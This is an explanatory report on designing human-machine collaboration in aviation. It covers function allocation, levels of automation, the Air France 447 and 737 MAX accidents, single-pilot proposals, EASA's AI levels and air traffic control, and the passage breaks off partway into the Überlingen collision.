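# Designing human-machine collaboration for different domains and roles

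## What human-centred automation means and how work is divided

Human-centred automation is designed to help people carry out responsibilities that remain theirs. Engineers and psychologists developed the idea mainly in aviation. How a machine should be designed depends on whose responsibilities it supports. For example, a computer might detect two aircraft on converging paths, work out a course change for one of them and, once the air traffic controller agrees, send the instruction to the cockpit. The controller needs to know whether the new course stays clear of every other aircraft nearby, while the pilot needs to know whether the aircraft can fly it with the fuel it has left and the ice on its wings. A display designed for the controller would not suit the pilot, because it would mostly show other aircraft.

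Fitts, Henneman and colleagues pointed out in *Human Engineering for an Effective Air-Navigation and Traffic-Control System* (1951) that pilots have first-hand knowledge of altitude, icing and fuel, while controllers know the weather, traffic and schedules over a wide area. They concluded that, other things being equal, the best-informed person should make the decision, close to where the information arises. Their report also began the study of function allocation, which means deciding which parts of a job go to people, which go to machines and which the two share.

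In the National Research Council's *The Future of Air Traffic Control* (1998), a panel of specialists turned human-centred automation into a procedure for designers. The panel recommended that designers choose what to automate based on people's strengths and weaknesses. They should then develop the tools with the people who will use them, test them in simulations with real operators, introduce them gradually and monitor the results closely. The panel opposed installing technology simply because it was available. The first step in the procedure requires a comparison of people with machines, which Fitts's group had already tried to write down.

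### Fitts's list

In the summer of 1950, ten psychologists under Paul Fitts began asking what people and machines should each do in a future American air traffic system. They considered options ranging from full automation to human controllers with better displays. To help choose, they compared what people and machines could do at the time.

| People seemed better at | Machines seemed better at |
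|---|---|
| Detecting very faint light or sound | Responding fast, with great and precise force |
| Recognising patterns of light or sound | Repetitive, routine work |
| Improvising and working flexibly | Holding information briefly, then erasing it |
| Storing a great deal for years and recalling what is relevant | Deductive reasoning, including calculation |
| Inductive reasoning, from many cases to a general rule | Doing many different things at once |
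| Exercising judgement | |

The entries were based partly on experiments and partly on what the group called informed opinion. On speed, for instance, the group cited flight tests in which disoriented pilots took an average of 1.55 seconds to begin righting the aircraft by their instruments. Any autopilot would react faster.

Read literally, the Fitts list assigns each function to whichever performs it better, human or machine. But its machine column describes the machines of 1951, and Fitts and colleagues warned that nobody could foresee what engineers would build later. Machines could not reason inductively then, but machine learning now does. In *Why the Fitts list has persisted throughout the history of function allocation*, de Winter and Dodou (2011) could already add some face recognition, lip-reading and statistical predictions that compete with human judgement. Machines have gained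 many more abilities since then.

By 1962, Fitts himself called the exercise "trivial and somewhat misleading". He argued that if psychologists understood how a person performs a function, they would have a mathematical model of it, and an engineer could then build a machine to perform it as well or better. On that view, the left-hand column mostly lists what psychology has yet to explain.

Updating the entries would still leave a problem with the method. The human factors researchers Sidney Dekker and David Woods argued in 2002 that people and computers have no fixed strengths to compare, because handing a task to a computer changes the work that remains and gives the person new strengths and weaknesses, often unplanned. Methods of this kind are also difficult to apply because they need figures on how well people will perform under the specific conditions of a new design. Jamieson and Skraaning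 recall that a reviewer, Price, still found this a general weakness in 1985, more than thirty years after the list appeared.

De Winter and Dodou still defend the list. They argue that it is simple, that it fits most of what engineers have automated, and that designers can seldom use rival theories of human-machine partnership to decide whether to automate a given function. The defence is fair, but it treats the list as a theory that explains past allocations, and a designer building a new system needs more detailed guidance.

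### Stages and levels

Most jobs involve gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) treats these as four stages of automation. The level of automation is how much of a stage the machine does, and a designer can set it separately for each stage. For choosing an action, the standard scale has ten steps and goes back to Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank in 1978.

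| Level | What the computer does |
|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help; the person decides and acts |
| 2 | Lists every available option |
| 3 | Cuts the options down to a few |
| 4 | Recommends one |
| 5 | Carries out its recommendation if the person approves |
| 6 | Carries it out unless the person vetoes it within a limited time |
| 7 | Acts, then always reports |
| 8 | Acts, and reports only on request |
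| 9 | Acts, and reports only when its own program calls for a report |
| 10 | Acts with no reference to the person at all |

The largest practical change comes between levels 5 and 6. Up to level 5, nothing happens unless the person acts, whereas from level 6 on, doing nothing counts as approval, even if the person is distracted, asleep or unsure. Levels 7 to 10 differ only in what the person finds out afterwards.

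The conflict tool from the opening example shows that stages can be automated to different degrees. Information gathering is highly automated, since the tool collects the position, heading and speed of every aircraft and perhaps greys out those that don't matter. Analysis is also highly automated, because the tool projects the paths forward and computes the time until two of them meet, which the controller would otherwise do mentally. Choosing an action is automated at level 4, because the tool recommends one change of course and the controller can refuse it. Carrying out the action is manual if the controller reads the instruction over the radio, and automatic if one keystroke sends it by data link. With data link, the controller loses the chance to reconsider while speaking.

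Calling this "level 4 automation" would therefore leave out most of what it does. The description also applies only to the controller. The pilot receives a single instruction that someone else has already approved, and can either follow it or report being unable to.

The National Research Council panel held that the highest level of automation for a task should depend on its uncertainty and risk. Passing responsibility for an aircraft to the next controller has predictable consequences, so a computer can do it. The outcome of sending an instruction to an aircraft is less certain, because the pilot may be unable to follow it or may follow it wrongly, so the panel wanted such decisions kept at lower levels of automation. *Designing automation for human use* (Parasuraman, 2000) gives a fuller set of criteria. The designer first considers how a proposed level would affect the person's workload,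 awareness of the situation, vigilance and skill, and then how reliable the machine is, how serious the consequences of a wrong decision would be, and how easily the system fits with everything around it.

In *Beyond Cooperative Robotics*, Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues object that function allocation and its successors all rely on levels of autonomy, both to rate the machine and to decide who does what. A level describes the machine but leaves out how the person and the machine depend on each other, which these researchers put at the centre of design. For example, two control rooms might each have a level 4 conflict tool. In one, the controller can see the projected paths behind each recommendation, and the tool takes account of a climb that the controller has just arranged by voice. In the other, the advice appears as a bare line of text and the tool has no record of the climb. The second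 controller has a much harder job, even though both tools are at the same level.

The objection seems right, and the scale's own users concede part of it. The National Research Council panel described the steps as qualitative and warned against treating them as a true ranking. Jamieson and Skraaning welcome models that also cover teamwork and trust. The scale is still useful because it makes designers write down who can stop an action, how long they have to do it, and whether anyone will tell them it happened. It also gives experimenters a common way to describe the conditions they compare, although they still dispute whether a higher level of automation makes people worse at handling failures.

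### Billings's principles

Charles Billings, at NASA's Ames Research Center, started from what the person needs. Airlines automated as much as they could in the 1970s and early 1980s, and their American trade association then complained that nobody had a scientific basis for dividing tasks between pilot and machine. Billings responded in *Human-Centered Aircraft Automation* (1991) with a set of principles, each of which leads to the next.

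The person must be in command, because the person remains responsible for the flight. To command well, the person must be involved, which requires information about the flight and what the automation is doing. The person must be able to use that information to monitor the automation. This works only if the automation is predictable, because a pilot who doesn't know what it should do next can't tell when it has gone wrong. Automated systems must also monitor the person for mistakes. Finally, each must know the other's intent. The MD-11 airliner, then just entering service, already had automation that tried to infer what its pilots intended in certain phases of flight and adjusted the aircraft and engines to match. This made it a practical question whether the pilots could tell equally well what the automation was trying to do.

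The case for machines that monitor people was strong. After American airliners began carrying ground proximity warning systems in 1975, there were far fewer crashes in which a crew flew a sound aircraft into the ground. The system sounds an alert and leaves the escape manoeuvre to the pilots, so they stay in command, as Billings wanted. But he also described how, after years of good service, crews can come to depend on warnings. Some had begun to treat them as their first line of defence, though they were meant to be the second. Before accidents at Detroit and Dallas, the crews apparently failed to check that they had set the aircraft up properly for take-off, and the automatic warnings that should have alerted them also failed.

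Fitts and colleagues had taken a stronger position on monitoring forty years earlier. They thought people monitor so poorly that, as a general rule, machines should monitor people, and they called watching automatic equipment one of the worst jobs to give anyone who has to stay alert. The chairman of the committee that sponsored their report wrote in its foreword that readers might well disagree and that experiments could settle the question.

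### What happens to people who watch

For their experiments, researchers needed a clearer account of what a well-informed person knows. Most of the field uses the one from Mica Endsley, an engineer who studied pilots and controllers. It divides situation awareness into three levels: perceiving what is happening, understanding what it means, and projecting what comes next. A controller perceives two aircraft at the same altitude, understands that their paths cross, and projects that they will come too close in four minutes. The levels can fail separately. A controller who has relied on a conflict-detection tool for months may still see both aircraft clearly but be slow to project what will happen, because the tool has been doing that.

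Endsley and Esin Kiris tested the effect of automation on awareness in a laboratory simulation published in 1995. The National Research Council panel cited their result, alongside basic memory research and accident investigations, as fairly compelling evidence that people are less aware of changes that another agent makes than of changes they make themselves. This is the main cause of the out-of-the-loop problem, in which people who have been watching a process intervene more slowly and less well than people who have been running it. The panel favoured the explanation that making a choice helps a person remember the resulting state. If so, a better display of what the automation is doing is necessary but not sufficient, because the person still has nothing to choose. The panel was more cautious about the size of the effect, and treated the experiment as a prototype for the data collection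 still needed.

In 1993, Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh found that when automation performed a task with high and consistent reliability, people detected its failures less often than when they did the same task by hand. This complacency effect was strongest in people with several tasks and much less apparent in people with only one, which suggests that those with several were directing their attention where it seemed to be needed. If so, telling them to try harder would not help much.

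In a 1996 follow-up, Parasuraman, Mustapha Mouloua and Molloy measured how well one remedy worked. People in a flight simulation handled several tasks while automation monitored engine status. Halfway through the session, the experimenters gave the engine task to the person for ten minutes, then returned it to the automation. Detection of engine malfunctions improved during the manual period, as expected. After the automation resumed, detection was still about 66 per cent better than before, and the benefit lasted some 20 minutes. The National Research Council panel thought the method was also promising for keeping skills fresh, though the experiment measured only monitoring. Performance can suffer if control passes back and forth too often, particularly when the person has no say in the timing.

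Automation can fail gradually in real use, whereas failures in laboratory studies are usually abrupt. A cruise ship ran aground off Nantucket after its satellite navigation lost a sensor signal and the ship drifted slowly off course without any obvious alarm. The crew had other ways of checking their position but didn't use them. This is an example of automation bias, the habit of relying on a machine's output, or on the absence of a warning, when other available evidence shows the machine is wrong.

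The British psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge had drawn much of this together in 1983, in a short paper called *Ironies of Automation*. Designers automate the parts of a job they know how to automate and leave the rest to the operator, the person working with the system in real time. That includes the hardest moments, when something happens that the machine can't handle. The operator has had little practice for them, because the machine has been doing the everyday work that used to keep people's skills up. So an operator who appears to do less needs more training than before. The rest of the time, the operator must monitor the machine, which is tiring and which people do badly. The more reliable the machine is, the rarer its failures are, and the more likely the operator is to miss one. De Winter and Dodou observe that the 1951 report already contained warnings about fading skills and about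 people having to take over suddenly, decades before computers made either one common.

The same National Research Council panel pointed out that automation can also improve situation awareness by combining scattered data into one clear picture, and that a controller with less to do may have more attention for the traffic. Controllers had lost some skill at entering data by hand, but this had not reduced safety. Losing a skill matters when someone will need it quickly after a failure.

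### The time margin

A designer can try to work out in advance how quickly a person must respond when automation fails. The time margin is the time available before harm minus the time a person needs to notice, understand, decide and act. It comes from the National Research Council panel's model of what happens after part of an automated air traffic system fails. The panel argued that the safety consequences of automation depend on this margin.

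Automation can shrink the margin between the time controllers have to recover and the time they need, even if the machine stays just as reliable. Controllers who have been out of the loop need longer to recover because they know less about the traffic and have had less practice at handling it. More tailored flight paths add to the difficulty because the traffic no longer follows the standard routes that controllers know. Airlines and governments also buy automation partly to fit more aircraft into the same sky, and closer spacing leaves less time before two aircraft meet and fewer safe ways to keep them apart.

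The margin can shrink quickly, as some made-up figures show. Suppose that before a new tool arrives, controllers have 120 seconds to resolve a conflict after a failure and need 40, which leaves a margin of 80. The tool works well, traffic increases, and the time available falls to 70 seconds. Controllers who now rely on the tool need 60 seconds when it fails. The margin is down to 10 seconds, but nobody would notice while the tool is running.

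The panel drew its own curves for the two quantities and called the one for recovery time plausible but hypothetical. Neither quantity has to worsen. A display that makes a conflict easier to understand shortens the time a person needs, and a tool that only spreads traffic more evenly may leave its density unchanged. The time needed also depends on the person, the problem's complexity, whether colleagues can help and whether anyone expected a failure. A designer therefore has to decide whose time to use, and the panel warned that the median and the slowest response can lead to very different conclusions. In the made-up case, a controller who needs 80 seconds instead of the typical 60 would finish 10 seconds too late.

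## Airline pilots who must take back control within seconds

An airliner's two pilots spend most of a long flight watching the automation. The autopilot holds the course and altitude, the autothrust holds the speed, and hours can pass with little to do except make radio calls, check the fuel and steer around storms. The automation may then disconnect without warning, leaving the pilots to fly manually, sometimes because of a failure that also affects the instruments they need.

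The pilot flying controls the aircraft's path, by hand or through the autopilot. The pilot monitoring checks that path, works the radio, reads out failure messages and speaks up about mistakes. These roles don't depend on rank, and captains often monitor while co-pilots fly. The two pilots need different information. The pilot flying must know where to point the nose and how much thrust to set. The pilot monitoring must know what has failed and what the other pilot is doing with the controls, but may not have time to find out both in a sudden failure.

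### Air France 447

On 1 June 2009, an Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. The French accident investigation agency, BEA, concluded in its *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012) that ice crystals had probably blocked the Pitot probes, the small tubes that measure airspeed.

The captain had left to rest about eight minutes before the speed readings failed. The co-pilot flying had 2,936 hours of experience, and the one monitoring had 6,547. The captain had implicitly chosen the less experienced co-pilot as his deputy but had not said so in front of both men.

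The aircraft stalled, meaning its wings met the air at too steep an angle and lost much of their lift. Pilots recover from a stall by lowering the nose.

| Time since the autopilot disconnected | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 seconds | The autopilot disconnects, followed by the autothrust |
| 5 seconds | A stall warning sounds briefly |
| 11 seconds | The pilot monitoring says they have lost the speeds |
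| 31 seconds | The left-hand speed display is correct again |
| 46 seconds | The stall warning returns and sounds for 54 seconds |
| 1 minute 37 seconds | The captain comes back |
| 4 minutes 23 seconds | The aircraft hits the sea |

The crew learned of the problem from the autopilot's loud disconnection alarm. The speed readings had begun to fall about a second earlier, but that was much harder to notice. The flight computers had detected the drop in several measured speeds and responded by switching to a backup set of control rules, called alternate law. Yet the cockpit's central message screen listed only the consequences, such as the loss of the autopilot and the change of law. It also displayed a maximum speed without a minimum, which the BEA thought could lead a crew to fear flying too fast.

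Billings wanted pilots to be informed about both the flight and the automation. The design failed that test immediately, because the computers had identified the fault but did not display it, so the crew had to work it out. Both pilots realised within about ten seconds that something was wrong with the speeds. But the messages made this look like one failure among many, and neither pilot called for the unreliable-airspeed procedure. They had practised it in a simulator some months earlier, but the simulated fault had produced no messages.

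Alternate law also changed how the aircraft responded to the stick. The computers still kept the aircraft roughly level in pitch without the pilot's help, but the stick now moved the roll control surfaces directly, so he had to correct every bank himself. The pilot flying moved the stick almost from stop to stop in roll while raising the nose to 11 degrees within ten seconds. The investigators could not establish why he kept pulling. Their possible explanations included shock, turbulence, a display that falsely showed a loss of about 300 feet, and his earlier wish to climb above the cloud. Neither co-pilot had trained to fly by hand at high altitude.

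At this point the automation became hard to predict. The stick now followed different rules for pitch and roll, and the protection that normally prevents a stall was gone. The message screen showed that protections had been lost but not which ones, and some remained. The pilot monitoring read out the change of control law, but the pilot flying may still have believed that the aircraft couldn't stall.

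The pilot monitoring noticed the climb and told his colleague several times to descend. The nose came down somewhat, but the aircraft kept climbing, and he went back to diagnosing the fault. He could not easily see what his colleague was doing, because the pilots' small side-sticks on an Airbus don't move together. He then switched his colleague's display to another source of air data when the original was about to recover, which prolonged the false speed reading. An altitude alert also sounded for 34 of the first 46 seconds.

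When the stall warning returned, the pilot flying selected full thrust and kept raising the nose. Neither man mentioned the warning. It had sounded briefly before, which may have made it seem false, and the loss of speed data had removed the mark on the speed scale that should have confirmed it. The aircraft was also shaking, but their training had linked shaking to both stalling and excessive speed.

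Another display, the flight director, may have misled him. Its crossbars show a pilot where to point the nose. The bars disappeared when the speed readings disagreed, then reappeared by themselves in a different mode, with a target climb rate of 1,400 feet per minute. The autopilot and autothrust, by contrast, would have stayed off until a pilot re-engaged them. The investigators weren't certain that he followed the bars, but thought the bars had probably influenced him.

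The stall warning behaved in a way that no crew could reasonably have expected. Below a measured speed of 60 knots, the computers treated the readings of the wing's angle as invalid, so the warning stopped while the aircraft was still deep in the stall. When the pilot flying correctly pushed the nose down, the readings became valid and the warning started again. At least twice he responded by pulling back, which was wrong but silenced the warning. The captain had returned just as the warning first stopped, and he never identified the stall either.

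The aircraft left its flight envelope, the range of speeds and angles in which it can fly safely, less than a minute after the autopilot disconnected. About a minute later it was falling with the wing at about 40 degrees to the air, and the investigators thought that only an exceptionally purposeful crew might still have recovered. The false readings lasted 29 seconds on the left-hand display and at most 61 seconds on the right. If the pilots had held a steady pitch and thrust for that minute, they would probably have come through safely.

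The crew's handling mattered, since earlier crews who lost their speed readings in cruise had stayed close to their flight paths. But the BEA found that those crews had not used the emergency manoeuvre either, and almost all who heard a stall warning had thought it irrelevant. The safety case for the aircraft therefore depended on responses that pilots seldom gave. It also depended on the crew steadying the aircraft before diagnosing the fault. These pilots never steadied it, so they had no opportunity to complete the diagnosis.

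### The 737 MAX and the authority to overrule

The automation disconnected on Air France 447, but on two Boeing 737 MAX flights it stayed active and opposed the pilots' inputs. Those flights crashed off Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people, according to Flight Safety Foundation's *NTSB Urges Changes in Aircraft Design Assessments* (2019).

The aircraft's Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) moved the horizontal surface on the tail to lower the nose when the wing's angle to the air became too steep. It relied on one angle sensor at a time, although the aircraft had two, and on both flights that sensor gave false readings.

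The pilots could override MCAS. A switch on the control wheel moved the tail surface back, and two other switches cut power to the motor that moved it. But MCAS could start again a few seconds after the pilot released the wheel switch. On earlier 737s, pulling back on the control column interrupted automatic nose-down movements, but MCAS bypassed that safeguard.

According to the aviation magazine Flying, Boeing provided no specific training on MCAS because it assumed that pilots would recognise an MCAS failure as runaway trim, a familiar fault in which the tail motor keeps running. The Indonesian crew therefore did not know that MCAS existed. Boeing described MCAS to airlines in writing after the first crash, but this did not remove the other obstacles to recognising a failure in flight.

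One of those obstacles was noise. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *NTSB cites competing pilot warnings and flawed safety assumptions* (2019) describes how the pilots in Ethiopia faced alarms that shook, clacked and lit up throughout the cockpit. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates American accidents and took part in both inquiries, addressed this problem in *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019). Its chairman, Robert Sumwalt, said the crews had not reacted as Boeing and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) assumed they would.

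NTSB investigators criticized the FAA for letting manufacturers assume a certain response from pilots without clearly telling the manufacturers to consider several simultaneous alerts, as AIN's *Test Assumptions Faulty During 737 Max Design, Says NTSB* (2019) explains. Aerospace America reported that Boeing had not tested MCAS failures with all the alerts that a real failure could trigger. The NTSB wanted such tests before the aircraft flew passengers again and wanted manufacturers to consider how an average pilot might react.

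Koenig and Krisher reported in *Safety board* that Boeing's position was that the pilots should have been able to diagnose the problem quickly and follow a longstanding procedure. There is some evidence for this. The evening before the first crash, another crew met the same fault in the same aircraft, cut the power to the tail motor and landed safely. That flight shows the procedure could work, but it is poor evidence that two busy pilots would find it in time, because the crew had a third pilot in the cockpit with no flying duties. The NTSB report did not analyse the pilots' actions, and its argument doesn't depend on whether they made mistakes.

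The pilots could switch MCAS off, but first they had to recognise what was moving the nose while they were fighting it. Before the MAX returned to service in late 2020, Boeing changed MCAS to compare readings from both sensors, act only once each time the wing's angle became too steep, and never move the tail further than a pilot could counter with the control column.

### Limits that pilots can and cannot exceed

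Designers also disagree about how far a computer should restrict a pilot's ordinary commands. In normal operation, Airbus's flight computers set hard limits. They keep the wing below its stalling angle however far back the pilot pulls the stick. Boeing chose soft limits for its 777 and 787. The controls become heavier as the aircraft approaches a limit, but a pilot who pulls hard enough can go past it.

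Hard limits are most useful when the pilot has no time to fly carefully. If a mountain appears ahead, the pilot can pull the stick fully back and get the steepest safe climb, without having to judge how close the aircraft is to a stall. The argument for soft limits is that designers can't foresee every emergency, and damaging an aircraft may sometimes be the only way to save it. In 1985 a China Airlines Boeing 747 dived about 30,000 feet over the Pacific, and the crew pulled out of the dive with forces well beyond the aircraft's design limit. The tail was badly damaged, but everyone survived. However, hard limits might have prevented the dive, which weakens the example.

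Hard limits also depend on sensors. In 2014 two angle-of-attack sensors froze on a Lufthansa A321 climbing out of Bilbao, and the stall protection pushed the nose down although the aircraft was not close to stalling. It lost about 4,000 feet before the pilots stopped the descent. They had to hold the stick back until they disabled the protection by switching off part of the air-data system. With a soft limit, they could have overcome the false command by pulling harder.

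In a conventional aircraft, a pilot has to pull back more and more to hold altitude as the speed drops, and that effort serves as a warning. The A330 lacks this cue, which regulators accepted because its protections normally prevent a stall. The crew of Air France 447 were flying in a form of alternate law that removed those protections without restoring the cue. The BEA noted that an A330 in this state could slow into a stall with nobody touching the stick if it had too little thrust.

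Hard limits make most sense where the danger develops faster than a pilot can judge it, several independent sensors agree, and the pilots can remove the limit with one simple action. The original MCAS was not a limit, but it would not have met the last two conditions, because it did not require several sensors to agree and pilots could not turn it off with one simple action.

### Flying with fewer pilots

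Aircraft manufacturers have proposed that one pilot could fly the cruise alone while the other sleeps, so that long flights would need fewer pilots. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) calls this extended minimum-crew operations, and uses the term single-pilot operations for a later possibility in which one person flies from departure to arrival. Both would have to be at least as safe as flying with two pilots.

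Dutch and German aerospace researchers studied the proposals for the agency through interviews, a large survey and experiments in A320 and A350 simulators. *Final Report on Risk Assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs* (Rutten, Zon and Roelen, 2025) combines the results on the cruise proposal. Pilots can already rest in their seats for up to 45 minutes, followed by 20 minutes to wake up fully. The proposed solo periods would last two to two and a half hours.

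The lone pilot would have to fly, navigate and communicate without anyone checking their work. In one simulated medical emergency, a pilot chose the wrong diversion airport, and the crew corrected the mistake only after the resting pilot returned. Pilots who called their colleague back early in a developing emergency had less work than those who waited. A good rule for when to end the solo period would therefore help, but the researchers could not write detailed criteria because the right moment depends on the flight and the pilot's condition.

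The second pilot may be slow to help after being woken, since earlier research suggests that sleep inertia, the grogginess after waking, can last up to 35 minutes. A later experiment found that sleep inertia had no effect on how crews performed after an interrupted rest, and they handled an engine fire as well as they did in normal two-pilot flight. These results are encouraging, but few pilots took part. Crews also said it was hard to work as a team again, partly because one pilot had gone so long without following the flight. Many struggled to observe a fixed recovery period, and some considered it unrealistic to keep a captain waiting during an emergency. The pilots who stayed at the controls reported being bored throughout.

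A fault like the one on Air France 447 would be over long before a sleeping colleague could help. On that flight, the captain returned within 97 seconds but could not work out what was happening. Rutten and colleagues considered a sudden deviation in airspeed and concluded that, to be as safe as a two-pilot crew, a lone pilot would need a system or procedure to help choose and cross-check the right actions.

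The lone pilot might also fall ill or asleep. A second pilot who is awake can notice and take over, but if the second pilot is sleeping, another person or a machine must detect the problem. A manufacturer suggested that cabin crew check on the lone pilot regularly, which might also relieve the pilot's boredom, but even a short interval between checks could be too long in a fast-moving failure.

EASA concluded that, with current cockpits, researchers could not sufficiently show that the cruise proposal is as safe as flying with two pilots. Its five main concerns were detecting an incapacitated pilot, fatigue and drowsiness, sleep inertia, cross-checking, and physical needs such as going to the toilet. The conclusion leaves open whether a future cockpit could be safe enough. Manufacturers had not given the researchers details of some of the systems meant to support a lone pilot, so nobody outside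 those companies could judge those systems.

The agency has since shifted its rulemaking to better technology for two-pilot cockpits, including systems that monitor pilots' alertness. It wants to see this technology improve safety in normal operations before it considers smaller crews. As of late 2026, European rules therefore still require two pilots on all commercial jets and on other commercial aircraft with more than nine passenger seats.

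The United States has tightened its rules for some jets much smaller than airliners. National Law Review's *FAA Ends Single-Pilot Exemptions for Certain Cessna Citation CE-500 Aircraft* (2026) reports that in September the FAA stopped granting exemptions that let one pilot fly certain Citations designed for two. The agency cited poor compliance, including falsified records, and an accident rate about twice that of other Citations flown by one pilot. Both groups of pilots flew alone, so the comparison doesn't measure how much a second pilot helps.

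### The European AI levels

Europe is keeping two pilots in the cockpit while preparing for AI to work alongside them. In a paper for Asian and Pacific regulators, EASA (2026) set out four levels of AI, based on the relationship between the system and its user.

| Level | What the AI does |
|---|---|
| 0 | Gathers and analyses information, with no direct user and no link to a decision |
| 1: assistance | Helps a person gather information, analyse it or decide |
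| 2: teaming | Makes decisions or takes actions automatically, under human oversight |
| 3: advanced automation | Runs operations with little or no human intervention at the time |

One candidate for level 1 is FOR-DEC AI, a cockpit tool from the company Kairós Aeroespacial. It is named after a decision method pilots use: facts, options, risks and benefits, decision, execution, check. Ryan (2026) reported in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* that the tool organises information, compares options and points out uncertainty, while the pilot decides. Such a tool might have caught the wrong diversion airport in the simulator. It would have been much less useful in the first 46 seconds of the Air France emergency, when the pilots had no attention to spare for comparing options.

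Level 2 is the larger change for a crew because the system can act without waiting for approval. The level doesn't specify how long the pilot has to intervene or how easily the pilot can tell what the system has done. MCAS was conventional software, so these AI levels don't cover it, but it also acted automatically while pilots were supposed to oversee it. A designer could label a function "level 2" and still give pilots too little time or information to intervene, as happened with MCAS.

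The agency seems aware of this. It warns in its paper that placing a human "in the loop" is not enough, and suggests that regulators ask whether the expected human role is realistic in both normal and abnormal operations. A serious attempt to answer that question would have shown that Boeing's assumptions about MCAS were unrealistic.

EASA's AI rules are unfinished. Its first proposal, published in November 2025, sets general standards for trustworthy AI in response to the EU's AI Act. It covers systems that assist people (level 1) or work with them (level 2). The comment period closed in March 2026, but Ryan reported that the agency had not published its responses by September. A second proposal will adapt the standards to particular parts of aviation. For level 3, EASA (2026) released draft guidance in June and took comments until 12 August. The guidance covers operations in which the human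 user may be elsewhere or not present.

### What pilots need from the cockpit

Pilots who take over suddenly need something safe to do before they understand the fault. After a loss of airspeed data, the display should show the pitch and thrust that will keep the aircraft flying, and a single message should name the failed readings and lost protections. The BEA asked regulators to consider a dedicated warning of this kind. It also asked them to review whether flight directors should return automatically and whether the stall warning should stop at very low measured speeds.

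The pilot monitoring needs to see or feel what the other pilot is doing. Some newer aircraft link the two side-sticks electronically so they move together, which would have made the persistent pulling on Air France 447 much easier to notice. Any function that can move the controls by itself should check more than one sensor, and pilots should know it exists. They should also be able to stop it with the same simple action whatever the cause, since they may not have time to identify the cause.

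Training has to include unexpected failures. Within months of the accident, Air France added simulator sessions on unreliable airspeed, with hand flying in alternate law at high altitude. But crews who know which exercise is coming can still perform far better than they would if the failure surprised them in flight. Designers should therefore measure how long crews take to respond without warning, with every alert the real failure would set off, and plan for the slower crews. If those crews need longer than the failure allows, the automation should hold a safe pitch and thrust until a pilot is ready to take over.

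## Air traffic controllers who keep many aircraft apart

An air traffic controller watches a radar screen, works out where the traffic will be in a few minutes and gives pilots instructions by radio or data link. The controller knows much less about any single aircraft than its pilot does, but needs a mental picture of all of them, including pairs that are still far apart but on converging paths.

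Instructions take time to work, so controllers must act before two aircraft look close on the screen. Two airliners on crossing paths at cruising speed can close on each other at about 700 knots, which shrinks the gap between them by five nautical miles, a common minimum distance under radar control, in less than half a minute. An airliner descending at a normal 1,000 feet per minute needs a minute to get 1,000 feet below the other.

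Two controllers often share a sector, a block of airspace. The radar controller talks to the pilots, while the planning controller looks further ahead for aircraft that will conflict after they enter the sector. The National Research Council's *Flight to the Future* (1997) described this work as still largely manual, with some automation, such as conflict warnings. It also ruled out simply hiring more controllers and giving each a smaller area, so growing traffic created pressure to automate.

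### A ceiling on automated decisions

In 1998, the National Research Council panel proposed a model of automation for air traffic control with three scales: gathering and integrating information, choosing an action, and carrying it out. The level of automation on the first scale depends on how fully the computer performs six functions. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens published a similar model with four stages two years later.

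| Function | What the computer does for the controller |
|---|---|
| Filtering | Highlights the aircraft that matter, or hides those that don't |
| Distribution | Sends information to the people who need it |
| Transformation | Turns positions and speeds into the time until two aircraft meet |
| Confidence estimates | Shows how reliable a position or forecast is |
| Integrity checks | Compares sensors with one another |
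| Handling requests | Responds to what the controller asks to see, ideally in ordinary language |

The panel favoured high automation for this work, provided it was reliable, because it helps where controllers are weak. Controllers can miss rare events, tend to see what they expect, and have trouble projecting complex flight paths or remembering details while solving a problem. They solve problems very well when they have accurate information that stays on the screen. In 1998 they could clearly outdo computers when a solution required creativity or knowledge from another field.

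The second scale is the ten-level one described earlier. The panel said that when a decision has uncertain and risky consequences, the computer should go no higher than level 4, where it recommends one action. The computer can therefore hand an aircraft to the next controller by itself, since the aircraft stays on its path, but it should only suggest a clearance, such as an instruction to descend.

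The third scale has only two settings, manual and automatic. It applies only while the controller still chooses the action, because from level 5 upwards the computer carries out the action. The National Research Council panel advised controllers to carry out a recommended action by hand or by voice, since this encourages them to review it. This manual step becomes more useful as the computer narrows the choice further.

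Designers could exceed the ceiling if they prevented the loss of vigilance, awareness, skill and teamwork, and if controllers could still recover from a failure. The panel left designers to judge how much uncertainty is too much, which makes the rule hard to apply in borderline cases. The rule's strength is that it covers more than the computer's accuracy, since even if a better computer chooses a better clearance, the pilot may be unable to follow it.

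The panel was similarly cautious about the cockpit. It wanted pilots to load data-link instructions into the flight computer themselves, so that an aircraft could not change course because of a message nobody had read. It also wanted controllers to use voice for unusual or urgent instructions.

Some planners wanted pilots to choose their own routes and keep themselves apart, an idea called free flight. The National Research Council panel preferred to keep authority centralised on the ground, because dividing it among many aircraft would create confusion about who was in charge. If authority did shift, everyone affected should be able to see who held it. The panel had already noticed that it sometimes shifted without the controller's knowledge, when collision-avoidance systems in cockpits commanded manoeuvres.

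### The Überlingen collision

The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS) uses signals between aircraft and works independently of controllers. At cruising altitude, it warns pilots of nearby traffic about 48 seconds before the closest approach. At about 35 seconds, it commands a climb or descent, and the units on the two aircraft coordinate so that one goes up and the other goes down.

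On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev airliner and a Boeing 757 cargo aircraft collided near Überlingen in southern Germany, killing all 71 people on the two aircraft. Controllers in Zurich were responsible for that airspace under an agreement with Germany, and only one was working in the control room.

*Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), by Germany's accident investigators, the BFU, describes how the controller's job had grown during the evening. His colleague had gone to rest, a practice that managers had tolerated on quiet nights for years, so he was doing the work of both the radar controller and the planner, plus some of the supervisor's duties. Then a delayed Airbus needed guidance into Friedrichshafen. He handled it from the next workstation, which used a different radio frequency and showed the radar map at a different scale.

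Technicians working on the control room's systems at the same time had put the radar into a backup mode that lacked the usual visual warning of conflicts, and nothing on the screen showed that the warning was missing. The main telephone lines were off and the backup line was faulty. The controller tried seven times to call Friedrichshafen about the Airbus.

| Time before the collision | In the cockpits | On the ground |
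|---|---|---|
| 5 min 21 s | The Tupolev's crew calls Zurich; both aircraft are at 36,000 feet | The controller now has both aircraft on one frequency |
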